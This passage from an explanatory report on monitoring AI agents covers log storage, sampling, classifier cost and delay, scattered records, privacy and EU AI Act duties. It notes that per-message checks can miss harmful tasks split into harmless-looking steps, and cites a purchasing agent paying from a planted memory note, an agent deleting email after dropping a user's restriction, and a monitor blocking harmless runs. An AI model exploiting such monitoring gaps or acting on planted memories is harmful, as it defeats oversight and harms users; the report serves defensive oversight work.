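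But the estimate omits the text of prompts, web pages and tool results, which an investigator needs to see what happened. With 8,000 bytes of text per event, a run would take up 8.5 megabytes, nearly 17 times as much. The estimate also omits backups, search indexes and the output of any model that checks the events. The largest omission is screenshots. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand screenshots take up between hundreds of megabytes and several gigabytes, and the harness cannot fetch them later because the screen will have changed.

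Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network engineers reduced a similar burden by sampling, for example by logging one packet in 1,000. Sampling works well for measuring traffic but poorly for detecting harm that builds up. If a harness kept a random one in 1,000 events, the chance of keeping both the purchasing agent's memory write on Monday and its payment on Thursday would be one in a million. An operator that has to sample should instead keep the complete history of a few agents.

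### Model calls, delay and scattered logs

Checks by a second model can cost more than storage. Anthropic's classifiers for harmful output originally added 23% to the cost of running the model. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more expensive one only on what the light check flagged. But if the light check judges each message separately, it may never flag a harmful task made of harmless-looking steps, and the second check, however capable, would not run on it.

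Delay varies far more between kinds of check. Shah and Kathrotia cite a median of 48 microseconds for writing a tamper-evident log entry and 8.3 milliseconds for scanning a call before it runs. Hossain and colleagues' software took 24 milliseconds to check an action against its history. A person using the team's linked screen took 33 seconds, over a thousand times as long, not counting the time before the person looked at the request. At that pace, the 14,700 daily false flags in the earlier example of a provider handling a million conversations would occupy 17 full-time reviewers.

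Different companies also often hold the records. A bank's agent might use one company's model, another's identity check and credit histories from a third, and Srikumar and Nguyen note that these companies do not share their logs. Missing records hinder monitoring as well as investigation. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the record, their software's recall on harm that builds up fell from 86% to 64%. The software also blocked actions it lacked the evidence to judge, and the agent completed only 77% of its harmless runs.

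### Private data in the log

A log detailed enough to show why an agent made a payment also contains bank details, emails and whatever else the agent read. Shah and Kathrotia propose restricting access to the full texts and replacing fixed identifiers with keyed hashes, which let software match records without revealing the identifiers to anyone who lacks the key. This matching does not work for screenshots, so a harness would have to crop them or black out personal details before saving them.

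Monitoring across sessions makes it harder to delete old data. Shah and Kathrotia propose that if text from a conversation ends up in the agent's memory, the operator should keep that part of the conversation as long as the memory exists, so that an investigator can trace the memory to its source. An operator that wants to delete conversations sooner would also have to delete the memories derived from them.

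### Matching monitoring to the risk

Few operators can afford to run every check on every step. They can choose which checks to run using the three factors that Partnership on AI proposes: stakes, reversibility and what the agent's design enables it to do. The stakes are high if the agent handles sensitive data or can create legal liability, and low if it schedules meetings or summarises text. Work in a test environment is reversible, unlike a payment. An agent that chooses its own tools and keeps memory between sessions needs more monitoring than one with a fixed procedure and no lasting memory.

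By these criteria, the purchasing agent needs strong controls because it handles financial data, makes payments that are hard to recover, and has persistent memory. But rating the agent as a whole would put the same resource-intensive checks on a search for office chairs as on a $6,200 transfer. The criteria are more useful when an operator applies them to each step.

| Step | Stakes | Can the company undo it? | Suitable monitoring |
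|---|---|---|---|
| Read a web page | Low | Yes | Record the source automatically |
| Save an account number | Low at first, high once a payment uses it | Yes, until a payment uses it | Record the source and mark the number as unverified |
| Pay a known account | High | Rarely | Automatic check of the amount and the account's history |
| Pay a new account | High | Rarely | Hold until an employee has phoned the supplier |
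| Report to the employee | Low | Mostly | Keep the report with the log |

The second row shows that the stakes of a step depend on what later steps do with its result, which is a problem for the proposal. Monday's memory write seems harmless, so an operator that logged only high-stakes steps would have no record of it on Thursday. The proposal gives summarising as an example of low-stakes work, yet a summary that drops a user's restriction can lead to deleted email. It is therefore safer to keep a lightweight record of every step and save model calls and human attention for steps that are hard to undo. The evening payment queue described earlier would also give a reviewer time to cancel a payment.

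### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include some agents, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the provider and the organisation that uses the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. People must also be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, which means they must understand its limits and be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. The Act specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which Yan's participants may have shown.

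For the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, legislators moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

An agent that decides whether people qualify for a loan would normally count as high-risk. Ordinary company purchasing is not on the list, so the purchasing agent's operator would probably have no duty under these provisions to keep a log. Even for a high-risk agent, six months of logs may be too little, because the agent can make a payment based on a note that has been in its memory for longer than that.
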